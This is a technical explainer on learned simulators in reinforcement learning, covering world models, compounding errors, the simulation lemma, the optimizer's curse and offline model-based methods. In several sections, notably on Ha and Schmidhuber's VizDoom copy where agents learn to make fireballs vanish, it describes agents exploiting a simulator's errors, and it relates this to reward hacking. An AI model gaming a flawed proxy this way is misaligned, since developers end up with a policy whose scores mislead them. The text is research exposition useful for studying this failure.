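# Learned simulators as substitutes for slow real-world outcomes

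## What a learned simulator replaces and how it is used

A learned simulator is a computer model fitted to records of past decisions and their results. It stands in for the real world while an AI system learns or while developers test the system. People build them because real results are often slow, expensive or rare.

Suppose a company wants software to decide which subscribers get a discount, and it counts a decision as good if the subscriber is still paying 90 days later. The developers try a rule, wait 90 days, revise the rule, and wait again. Ten successive revisions take 900 days, about two and a half years. More computers don't help, since each revision depends on the previous result. The company could try ten rules at once in 90 days, but then the developers couldn't use the results of one rule to improve the next. A simulator that predicts the 90-day result from what the company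 knows on day one can score all ten revisions in minutes. The scores are useful only if they resemble the real 90-day results, and checking that still requires real outcomes.

### Policies, returns and world models

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (the agent) learns by acting and receiving rewards. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) illustrate all of it with a small exercise in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. A shop holds up to five widgets. Each day the owner orders zero, two or four more, and some customers come. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, which here is the owner's rule for how many widgets to order. The reward is the day's profit, which is 1.2 for each widget sold, minus 1 for rent, 0.05 for each widget already in storage and the square root of the number ordered. If the owner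 has one widget, orders four and gets three customers, the profit is 0.55 and two widgets are left. If the owner orders nothing the next day and two customers come, the profit is 1.30.

Running a policy step by step like this, in the shop or in a simulation of it, gives a rollout. The policy's return is the total reward it collects over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

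Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over random outcomes, which in the shop are the possible numbers of customers. With $\gamma=0.9$, the two days above contribute 0.55 + 0.9 × 1.30 = 1.72.

After three years, the owner has logged data on each day's stock, order and profit, all collected under the owner's ordering habits. A model fitted to this data to predict the results of an order is a world model. It becomes a learned simulator when someone uses it instead of the shop to train or test ordering rules.

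*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Sherry Yang, 2026) divides a world model into three parts: dynamics, which predict the next situation; a reward model, which predicts how good the result is; and a distribution of tasks, which supplies realistic starting points. In robotics, a video generator can provide the dynamics, a model that handles both images and text can classify the video as a success or failure, and edited pictures of real scenes can provide the starting points. The starting points are easy to neglect, but even a simulator with perfect dynamics gives misleading scores if they are unrealistic, for example if every episode begins with a tidy table.

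"World model" has other meanings too. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that people think by trying things out on a small internal copy of the world. It sorts current systems into renderers, which output pictures, simulators, which output the state of a world, and planners, which output actions. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction that matters most for decisions. A model can predict what usually comes next in the records and still fail to predict what would come next if someone chose differently. Suppose the shop's owner always ordered four widgets before a festival. The log then shows large orders followed by large sales, and a policy trained on that association would order four every day, even though the festival brought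 the customers.

### Why put a model between the agent and the world

Sherry Yang's position paper reports almost no experiments. She starts from the premise that reinforcement learning has produced superhuman agents where actions are quick to try, as in board games. When a single action means training another machine-learning model for days or waiting months for a laboratory result, the time each action takes is the bottleneck.

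Lost time is only part of the damage, because long delays also upset the learning itself. In a typical large training system many copies of the agent act at once while a central learner keeps updating the policy. When rewards arrive late, the learner has moved on, and each result belongs to a policy that no longer exists. The usual correction multiplies the result by a ratio:

$$w=\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{then}}}$$

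Here $p_{\text{now}}$ is the probability that the current policy would take the same action in the same situation, and $p_{\text{then}}$ is the probability under the old policy that took it. If each update makes an action 5 per cent likelier, the ratio is 1.6 after ten updates and 11.5 after fifty. If each update makes it 5 per cent less likely, the ratio after fifty is 0.08. A few results with huge ratios then outweigh all the others. Common algorithms guard against this by clipping, which stops a result from pushing the policy any further once its ratio is too far from one, but if nearly every ratio is too far from one, there is almost nothing left to learn from. Yang adds that expensive actions tend to be rare and to carry large rewards or penalties, so the problem is worst for the most important decisions.

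This problem is worse when the updates push the policy in a consistent direction, because a policy that moves back and forth drifts less. The learner could avoid this by not updating until the results are in, but that would bring back the 900 days.

Yang also gives a reason to use a simulator even when the real environment is fast. A live bank account responds quickly, but people wouldn't want an agent to learn there by trial and error.

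Yang argues that the alternatives all fall short. Imitating experts requires costly demonstrations and produces agents that do poorly on unfamiliar tasks. Learning a policy directly from a fixed log, without a model, is unstable and usually works for only one task. Hand-written simulators differ from reality in ways that hurt the policy's performance. Learned simulators also have this problem, and Yang herself describes generated video with invented details and agents that exploit a simulator's quirks. Her evidence does not establish her conclusion that learned world models are the only scalable path. The paper's one experiment shows that the training loss of video models kept falling as they grew from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, but it does not show whether policies trained in the larger models perform better.

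A simulator lets developers use each real result many times, but it doesn't add new real results. If the company in the opening example never offered a discount to customers of ten years, developers can't learn from a million rollouts how those customers would have reacted to one.

### Equations, data and digital twins

Simulators differ in how much their builders write down and how much is learned from data. In the widget exercise, the stock follows simple arithmetic (what was there, plus what arrived, minus what sold), and the builder only has to estimate how often zero, one, two, three or four customers come. This simulator is a set of equations with fitted parameters. A neural network trained on the three years of records would be learned wholly from data, so it would have to learn from examples that selling three widgets out of five leaves two. A hybrid would keep the arithmetic and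 use a learned model for demand, which might depend on the weather or the day of the week in ways no one can write down.

Equations hold up better than learned models in situations the log doesn't cover, as long as the equations are right. Learned models can capture effects that no engineer thought to include, but it is harder to tell where they stop working. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) points out that the region where a learned simulator can be trusted depends on its training data, so the region's boundary is statistical and nobody has specified it in advance.

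The term "digital twin" applies across these kinds and means a simulation of one particular thing. It emerged around 2010 from planning work at NASA. The main early users were aerospace engineers, who used digital twins to monitor airframes and decide when to service engines. *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives a stricter definition. A twin must mimic a specific system, take in fresh data from it, make predictions and inform decisions, with information flowing both ways between the twin and the system. For example, an engine's twin takes in sensor data after each flight, and its forecasts guide that engine's maintenance.

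Medical researchers use the term much more loosely. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) checked 149 studies that claimed to have built or evaluated a human digital twin, and only 18 met the Academies' definition. The largest group, 56 studies, personalised a model to a patient but didn't update it with new data or use it to inform decisions. Another 15 had cohorts of virtual patients that didn't represent particular real people. Just one system acted on the patient automatically, through a defibrillator. About 43 per cent of the models were empirical, 32 per cent were mechanistic (built from equations about the body) and the rest were hybrids. Only two of the 149 studies explicitly mentioned verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, the standard checks on whether a model computes what it should, whether it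 matches reality and how uncertain its results are. The label "digital twin" in a medical paper is therefore no evidence that anyone compared the model with the patient.

### Training, ranking and supplementing

A simulator can train a policy, rank existing policies, or supplement a real experiment. Yu and colleagues argue that no single score can rate a world model across uses like these, because each use depends on different properties of the model.

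Of the uses of a learned simulator, training places the greatest demands on its accuracy. The learner tries huge numbers of behaviours and moves towards whichever ones score well, including any that score well only because the simulator is wrong (model exploitation). The simulator therefore has to be accurate for policies that don't exist yet when its builders fit it. Good predictions on held-out records are weak evidence of that. Yu and colleagues cite an older finding, known as objective mismatch, that accuracy in predicting one step ahead is often uncorrelated with how well the resulting policy performs. Errors also compound during a rollout, because the model builds on its own earlier predictions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) accordingly measures a simulator by how well policies trained in it perform outside it.

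In principle, a simulator can misjudge success rates and still rank policies correctly, for instance if it underrates every policy by ten points. *PrimeSim* (2026), which presents a world model for robots, tested this with eight versions of a robot-control policy whose success rates ran from 29.3 to 85.0 per cent. Each version attempted tasks from the same 300 starting states, once in LIBERO, an established robot simulator, and once inside the world model. The world model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. A publicly released video model, adapted to the same tasks, reached a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. But it underrated the three strongest policies, with true rates of 79, 82 and 85 per cent, by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. This put the best policy at 66.7 per cent, behind both of its closest rivals, so a developer using the video model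 to choose the best policy would have chosen the wrong one. The true rates in this test came from LIBERO, which is itself a simulator, so the result is only weak evidence about physical robots.

Accuracy can also vary with the policy under test. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) describes a simulator built from the historical product data of a business that ran a new policy on some products and a baseline policy on the rest. Simulated results for the new policy matched reality better on the products that had run under it. Some of that gap would appear even with an accurate simulator, because the real results for the other products came from the baseline policy. Still, a simulator that is accurate for a past policy may not be accurate for a new one.

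To supplement an experiment, a simulator needn't even be unbiased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number $n$ of real robot trials, simulate each of those same trials, and then simulate $N$ more. Writing $Y_i$ for a real score and $f_i$ for the simulated one, they estimate the policy's true average as

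$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i$$

If the simulations average 0.70 and the real trials average 0.08 less than their paired simulations, the estimate is 0.62, and the simulator's bias cancels. The method needs simulated and real results to be correlated, so that trials that go well in simulation tend to go well in reality. With 60 real trials, 700 extra simulations and a correlation of 0.72, the confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved over 25 per cent of the robot trials otherwise required for the same precision. At a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20 per cent. At about −0.05 there was no saving, and more simulations could not have changed that, because the correction term still rests on 60 differences. The simulator in these experiments was a physics engine, but the formula works the same way for a learned one. Saving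 a quarter of the trials is modest compared with cutting 900 days to minutes, but the confidence interval stays valid even when the simulator is bad.

### Dyna and the fixed log

The classic way to train with a learned model keeps the real world in the loop. Richard Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, called it Dyna. The agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. At each real step it acts, observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and adjusts the estimate:

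$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)\right]$$

The term in brackets is a new estimate, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action $b$ in the next state. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. The agent then stores the same transition in its model of the world. Next, it picks some state-action pairs it has met before, uses the model to predict what follows, and applies the same formula to those imagined steps. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the number of imagined steps per real step controls how heavily the agent relies on its model. Increasing this number makes sense while imagined experience takes little time or money to generate compared with real experience.

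The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, by Leslie Kaelbling and colleagues, compares Dyna with ordinary Q-learning (the formula above, applied to real steps only) in a maze of 3,277 states. Q-learning needed 531,000 real steps to find the best policy. Dyna needed 62,000, but used nearly six times as much computation. At one real step per day, 62,000 steps would still take 170 years. When outcomes are that slow, developers cannot train from scratch, so they use existing records.

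Reuse also multiplies mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that one wrong transition in the model can reinforce a wrong value many times. Sutton expected errors, and the abstract of his 1991 paper *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* refers to "probabilistic and ofttimes incorrect world models". Dyna can tolerate them because the agent keeps acting. If the model wrongly predicts a reward behind a door, the agent soon goes through the door, finds nothing, and corrects the model. The opposite error lasts longer, because an agent that wrongly expects nothing behind the door has little reason to look.

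The simpler method is to collect a log once, fit a model to it once, and optimise a policy inside that model. Gammelli and colleagues say this works for fairly well-behaved systems whose records cover most situations and actions. It also assumes that the system doesn't change. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Everest Yang (2026) doubled gravity or halved motor strength partway through a simulated robot's training. An agent that detected the change from a jump in its prediction errors, then discarded its outdated experience, recovered substantially faster than one that carried on training. A model fitted once can't be used to detect changes this way because there are no new observations to compare with its predictions.

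Sherry Yang recommends training the agent mostly in the world model, running it sparingly in the real world, and using each real result to correct both the model and the policy. The discount company could run ten revisions in simulation, try the last one on real subscribers for 90 days, and refit the model with the results. If it has only a fixed log and runs no such trial, the model's errors stay uncorrected while the policy is optimized against it.

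## Why a policy can profit from a simulator's errors

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from *World Models*, in which Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of one level of VizDoom, a version of the shooter Doom adapted for AI research. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player can only dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 counts as solving the level.

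To build the copy, Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die, based on the current numbers, the chosen move and its memory of the game so far. The policy was much smaller, with 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm tried many settings of these parameters inside the copy and moved towards those that kept the player alive longest.

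In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that, in some games, kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually steer the model into states far from its training data, where its predictions are wrong. The policy also received the second network's memory as an input, which made the tricks easier to find, much as reading the game engine's memory would help a Doom player find exploits.

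Their remedy was to make the copy more random. The second network outputs a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the copy samples from it. At higher temperatures fireballs fly less predictably and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason, so a trick that relies on one exact response stops paying off. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of five temperatures and then ran it 100 times in the real game:

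| Temperature | Average score in the copy | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves scored 210 in the real game, so the agents with the best simulated scores had learned nothing useful. The top row, at a temperature of 0.10, shows an ordinary modelling error that the agent didn't need to exploit. The simulator never samples a new fireball at that temperature, so the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, and almost any policy gets a near-perfect score. The fireball-extinguishing moves are better evidence of exploitation.

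The simulated scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, so they don't show that 1.15 is the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber could learn that only by playing the real game. That was easy for them, but with 90-day outcomes it would mean running the trials that the simulator is supposed to replace.

### How errors grow during a rollout

A simulator can also mislead without any clever search, because each prediction builds on the last. Suppose the model's prediction of the next state is off by at most $\epsilon$, and any existing gap between the predicted and real states grows by at most a factor $L$ per step. After $H$ steps the gap is at most

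$$\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1})=\epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

where the right-hand side applies when $L$ is not 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits this growth rate to a 2018 paper by Asadi and colleagues. Take an error of 0.01 per step and a rollout of 50 steps. If the system damps disturbances ($L=0.9$), the final gap is at most 0.10. If it merely passes them on ($L=1$), the limit is 0.50, and if it amplifies them by a tenth each step ($L=1.1$), the limit is 11.6. The same model accuracy can therefore be ample for a heated room, which drifts back towards its set temperature, and hopeless for a pole balanced on end.

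*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) used simulated and real data to compare how the system, the data collection and the model training affect prediction errors. The system's dynamics had the most influence on how large the errors became and how they grew, which limits how much developers can reduce them with a better network. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews remedies, such as periodically correcting the rollout with real observations, and concludes that several help but none eliminates the problem. It describes tasks with a lot of physical contact as especially hard because their dynamics change abruptly. For example, a gripper that is a millimetre off may knock a cup over instead of holding it.

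### What the simulation lemma guarantees

Developers care less about errors in predicted states than about errors in returns. The classic result connecting the two is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

$$|V^\pi_s-\hat V^\pi_s|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

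Here $V^\pi_s$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in reality, starting from state $s$, and $\hat V^\pi_s$ is its expected return in the simulator. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, episodes have no fixed end, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The largest error in the predicted reward is $\epsilon_R$. The transition error $\epsilon_T$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulator's probability and the real probability of each next state, measured in the state where that sum is largest. Half of $\epsilon_T$ is the total variation distance in that state, which is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states.

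Suppose the simulator gets every reward right but misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step, so that $\epsilon_R=0$ and $\epsilon_T=0.02$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 0.99 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.0001) = 99, and the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A policy with a simulated return of 99.5 could have a real return of 0.5, so the lemma rules out almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 0.9 against a highest possible return of 10, which is quite informative. The difference comes from the squared term, which arises because a longer horizon gives errors more steps in which to occur and makes each error affect a longer future.

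Lobel and Parr show that the classical bound is too pessimistic. Its usual proof lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1 per cent at every step without limit, so after 200 steps it would have misplaced 200 per cent of the probability. In fact, at least 99 per cent of whatever was still right stays right at each step. After 100 steps, at least 37 per cent of the simulated probability still agrees with reality. Counting this way gives

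$$|V^\pi_s-\hat V^\pi_s|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

In the same example, the new bound is about 49.7 instead of 99 when the discount factor is 0.99, and 0.83 instead of 0.9 when the discount factor is 0.9.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no better general bound is possible. In one version, a machine earns 1 per step and has a 1 per cent chance at each step of breaking down permanently. A simulator without breakdowns predicts a return of 100, while the real return is about 50.3. A developer could easily build this simulator by fitting a model to a short log in which the machine happened not to break.

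The lemma bounds the difference between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in the real environment. A policy trained in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice that bound, because the simulator may underestimate the best policy by the full bound and overestimate the trained one by the same amount. At a discount factor of 0.99, the shortfall can reach 99.5 out of 100, so even the tight bound guarantees almost nothing for training. At 0.9, it can reach about 1.7 out of 10.

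All these figures assume that the error stays within 1 per cent in every state a policy could reach. Testing the simulator on held-out records can't confirm this, because it only measures the average error over the situations in the log, and none of those situations involves a policy that extinguishes fireballs.

### Picking the best of many scores

The simulator for the discount company predicts the 90-day result in one step, so its errors cannot compound. But choosing the policy with the best score can still favor one whose score is too high because of those errors.

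Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and the simulator scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average score is about right, but the top score is on average about 3.2 too high, because it belongs to the policy with the largest positive error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse and showed that decision-makers should expect to be disappointed by the option they choose, even if every estimate is unbiased.

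The more policies a search covers, the more its best score tends to overstate how well the chosen policy would really do. The methods in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give an expected overstatement of about 1.5 standard deviations of simulator error for 10 policies, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. This slow growth depends on the errors having thin tails, as in a bell curve. If a simulator is slightly wrong almost everywhere and extremely wrong in a few places, a search that reaches one of those places can find a policy whose score is inflated by far more than three standard deviations.

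The optimizer's curse is weaker when policies really differ in value. In a correction Smith and Winkler published in 2007, the option with the highest estimate among three equally good ones falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall drops to 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the shortfall is 0.07 and the choice is right 98 per cent of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case, less than half the correct figure.

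*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for larger searches. If the comparison score of the existing policy is itself unbiased, the winner's gain is overstated on average by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (3.2 for 1,000). If real differences and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, then $\sigma$ is 1.41 and $h^2$ is one half. The best of 1,000 policies looks 4.6 better than average and really is 2.3 better. The developer has still found a good policy, but should expect only half the promised gain.

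Developers can check the winning policy by scoring it again in the simulator. This helps if the error came from chance events in a few rollouts, since those events will differ in new rollouts, but an error built into the simulator will recur every time. A stronger check is to fit a second simulator to separate records, then use one simulator to choose the policy and the other to judge it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that even this check can fail.

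Bastani and colleagues' simplest example has one number to choose, such as a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises steadily to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then plunges to 0 at the maximum dose. An analyst with unlimited data from randomly chosen doses fits a straight line through zero. The line's typical (root-mean-square) error is only 0.06. But the line keeps rising, so the optimiser picks the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 and the real benefit is zero. A second line fitted to new data would be just as wrong, because a straight line can't follow the drop. A more flexible model may not solve the problem either. Such models need regularisation, a pull towards simpler answers where data is thin, and Bastani and colleagues construct a second example in which the optimiser exploits the bias this creates.

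Bastani and colleagues also tested the problem at a realistic scale, using the task of matching refugees to 43 locations so that more of them have jobs after 90 days. They generated artificial data in which no assignment policy could beat random assignment. Model-based evaluation still produced estimates of around 60 per cent gains. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent with the same kind of evaluation. The method would have produced large estimates whether or not the published gains were real, though this doesn't prove that they were false. After seeing the critique, one of the original teams estimated its gains again without relying on predicted outcomes, and Bastani and colleagues accept that the new method can establish them.

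Researchers often evaluate a decision with the same model they used to optimise it. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model to data, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 used a model to evaluate the result, and 35 used the same model they had optimised against.

### When a simulator reverses preferences

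An inflated forecast matters less if the simulator still puts policies in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation in terms of that order. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's real return and $\hat J(\pi)$ its simulated return. A simulator is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains some pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad\hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)$$

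By this definition, the video model that ranked the best of eight robot policies behind two weaker ones was exploitable. PrimeSim, the world model that ranked all eight correctly, was unexploitable on those eight.

The main theorem covers larger sets, those that include some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. On such a set, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in their real order, or unless all the policies have equal returns in the simulator or in reality. The theorem applies to the set of all policies. It also applies to the set of policies whose returns are within some small distance of the best, so developers can't avoid reversals by considering only good policies.

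The proof considers small changes to any policy's action probabilities. One direction of change raises simulated return fastest, and one raises real return fastest. If these directions differ, some change raises simulated return and lowers real return. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies, one with the higher simulated return and the other with the higher real return. The paper also proves that if the directions agree throughout a region of policies, however small, then ranking all policies by simulated return gives the same order as ranking them by real return. The theorem covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't strictly apply to a robot with continuous joint angles.

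The definition copies one that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a stated reward that fails to capture what its designers wanted. In model exploitation, the error is in the predicted consequences rather than the reward. Both problems are unavoidable in the same sense on large sets of policies, but they differ when a developer has only a finite list. For reward hacking, under mild conditions, there is always some imperfect reward that never reverses the true reward's preference between two policies, although it may tie policies that the true reward separates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that an imperfect simulator with the corresponding property does not always exist.

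The paper's counterexample is less worrying than it sounds. It has two states, two actions and three policies, and the guarantee fails because every possible simulator ranks the three policies correctly, leaving no ordering errors to exploit. It remains an open question whether some simple condition guarantees safety on finite lists.

### The safe horizon and the size of the loss

Since tiny reversals rarely matter, the paper also defines a graded version. A simulator is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if it reverses some pair by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides, so that reality favours one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and the simulator favours the other by more than $\varepsilon$. For this to happen, the simulator's errors on the two policies must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one of them must exceed $\varepsilon$. Lobel and Parr's bound rules that out if the horizon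 is short enough. The paper calls the longest horizon that is short enough the safe horizon, $H$. It can be written as

$$H=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}+\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces at any step, and rewards again lie between 0 and 1. If the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most $H$, no reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ can occur. With an error $\delta$ of 1 per cent and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 1 unit of return, $H=1+\sqrt{100}=11$ steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. To extend the horizon about ninefold, to 100 steps, at the same tolerance, the developers would need to cut the error about a hundredfold, to about 0.01 per cent.

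Developers can respond by using a lower discount factor in the simulator than the one they care about. The paper notes that its result fits earlier work by Nan Jiang and colleagues, who recommended shorter planning horizons when data is scarce. But a lower discount factor makes the policy short-sighted, which is a poor fit for a problem whose reward arrives after 90 daily steps.

The safe horizon is a worst-case guarantee, so actual reversals can be much smaller than it allows. The paper illustrates this with a three-state problem in which returns can't exceed 10 and policies differ in a single action probability. One simulator misplaced up to 81 per cent of the probability at a step, yet its largest reversal was 0.66, against a limit of 8.79. A second misplaced less, up to 64 per cent, but produced a reversal of 4.35 because its errors happened to favour the wrong policies. A third misplaced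 up to 14 per cent and produced no reversals.

A reversed pair also doesn't necessarily cause harm. Developers deploy the policy with the highest simulated return, so a reversal between two mediocre policies doesn't affect their choice. If both policies in a pair have real returns within 0.1 of the best, choosing the worse one reduces the real return by at most 0.1. The theorem doesn't establish whether a given training method will find a harmful reversal, or how quickly.

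However, the definition misses some serious failures. A VizDoom copy in which no monster ever fired would give every policy the same perfect score. It would reverse no preferences, so it would count as unexploitable, but it would be useless for choosing a policy. The copy at a temperature of 0.10 was close to this, and the agent trained in it did no better than random moves in the real game.

Some systems trained with learned models show little sign of exploiting the models' errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that simulates a short stretch of the future, takes one real action, observes the result and plans again. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, its predicted and actual returns differed only slightly over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the short horizon and constant replanning, and cautions that its models for other tasks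 may be less accurate. Replanning requires a prompt observation after every action, which is hard to get when the outcome is whether a subscriber cancels in three months. When developers have only a fixed log, they often use an uncertainty penalty to limit exploitation by lowering the simulated reward wherever the model seems unreliable.

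## Benchmark tasks: learning control from a fixed log

Researchers developed uncertainty penalties mostly on benchmark tasks, where an agent must learn to control a simulated robot from a fixed log. The most common benchmark, D4RL, includes three running robots: Hopper, which has one leg, and Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which have two. Each robot comes with several logs. The random log comes from an untrained policy, and the medium log from a partly trained one. The mixed (or medium-replay) log holds everything the partly trained policy did while learning, and the medium-expert log combines medium and expert runs. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert.

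D4RL uses a physics engine in place of the real world, so researchers can test a finished policy in minutes. This lets them find out why a method fails, which would be much harder if every test took 90 days.

### The standard algorithm

Most methods share one procedure, which Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out before taking it apart. It resembles Dyna without the real steps:

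1. Train an ensemble of neural networks on the log. Each learns to predict the next state and the reward.
2. Pick a state from the log and run the current policy from there in the learned model for $k$ steps, typically between one and five. Do this for thousands of starting states.
3. Mix the simulated steps with logged ones. In Sims and colleagues' experiments, logged steps made up either 5 or 50 per cent of the mixture.
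4. Move each value estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$, as in Dyna, except that the next action is the one the policy $\pi$ would choose and not necessarily the best one.
5. Adjust the policy towards actions with higher estimates, then return to step 2.

The rollouts are short because prediction errors compound. But an episode on these tasks can last 1,000 steps, so the value estimate at the end of a rollout has to cover the rewards from all later steps. If every step earns the same reward and the discount factor is 0.99, a five-step rollout supplies 5 per cent of the return and the estimate supplies the rest.

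### Penalising uncertainty or stopping the rollout

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, found that this procedure already beat a comparable method without a model on two fixed-log tasks. They then changed the reward to stop the policy from exploiting the model's errors:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates how wrong the model is about an action in a given state, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts.

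The justification is a lower bound on the real return. Imagine an episode that runs entirely in reality. Now let the simulator generate the first step and reality generate the rest. The expected return changes by $\gamma g$, where $g$ is the average real value of the simulator's next state minus the average real value of the true next state. Let the simulator generate the second step as well, then the third, and so on. Adding up the changes gives the whole gap between the simulated return $\hat J$ and the real return $J$:

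$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}g(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The hat on $\mathbb{E}$ means the average is over rollouts in the simulator. If $\lambda u$ is at least $\gamma|g|$ everywhere, the penalty removes at least as much reward as the simulator's errors could have added, so the policy's real return is at least as high as its penalised return.

This guarantee requires a large penalty, reflecting the same pessimism as the simulation lemma. With rewards between 0 and 1, and with $u$ equal to the share of probability that the model misplaces, the argument needs $\lambda=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at a discount factor of 0.99. Misplacing 1 per cent of the probability would then reduce the reward by 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1.

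The model's true error is unknown, so Yu, Thomas and colleagues estimate it from the spread of outcomes that the networks predict. Many later methods instead use the disagreement between networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that disagreement is meant to measure uncertainty caused by limited data, rather than randomness in the environment. Neither estimate is guaranteed to be at least as large as the true error. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the MOPO paper gives no specific penalty that provably works.

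A single decision by the discount company shows what the penalty does. Suppose the log contains many 10 per cent discounts and few 40 per cent ones, and five networks predict the profit from one subscriber:

| Discount | Five predictions | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus 2 × deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $58, $59, $60, $61, $62 | $60 | $1.40 | $57 |
| 40 per cent | $55, $70, $80, $90, $105 | $80 | $17 | $46 |

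Without a penalty, the policy offers a 40 per cent discount. With $\lambda=2$ it offers 10 per cent, and the switch happens at a $\lambda$ of about 1.3. The log doesn't show what the larger discount really earns, so we can't tell from it whether the penalty helps. If the larger discount really earns $80, choosing the smaller one costs the company $20 per subscriber.

The networks also all learn from the same records, so they can share a mistake that their disagreement doesn't reveal. In the widget shop with its festival orders, every network could learn that large orders bring customers, and the penalty on this mistake would be close to zero.

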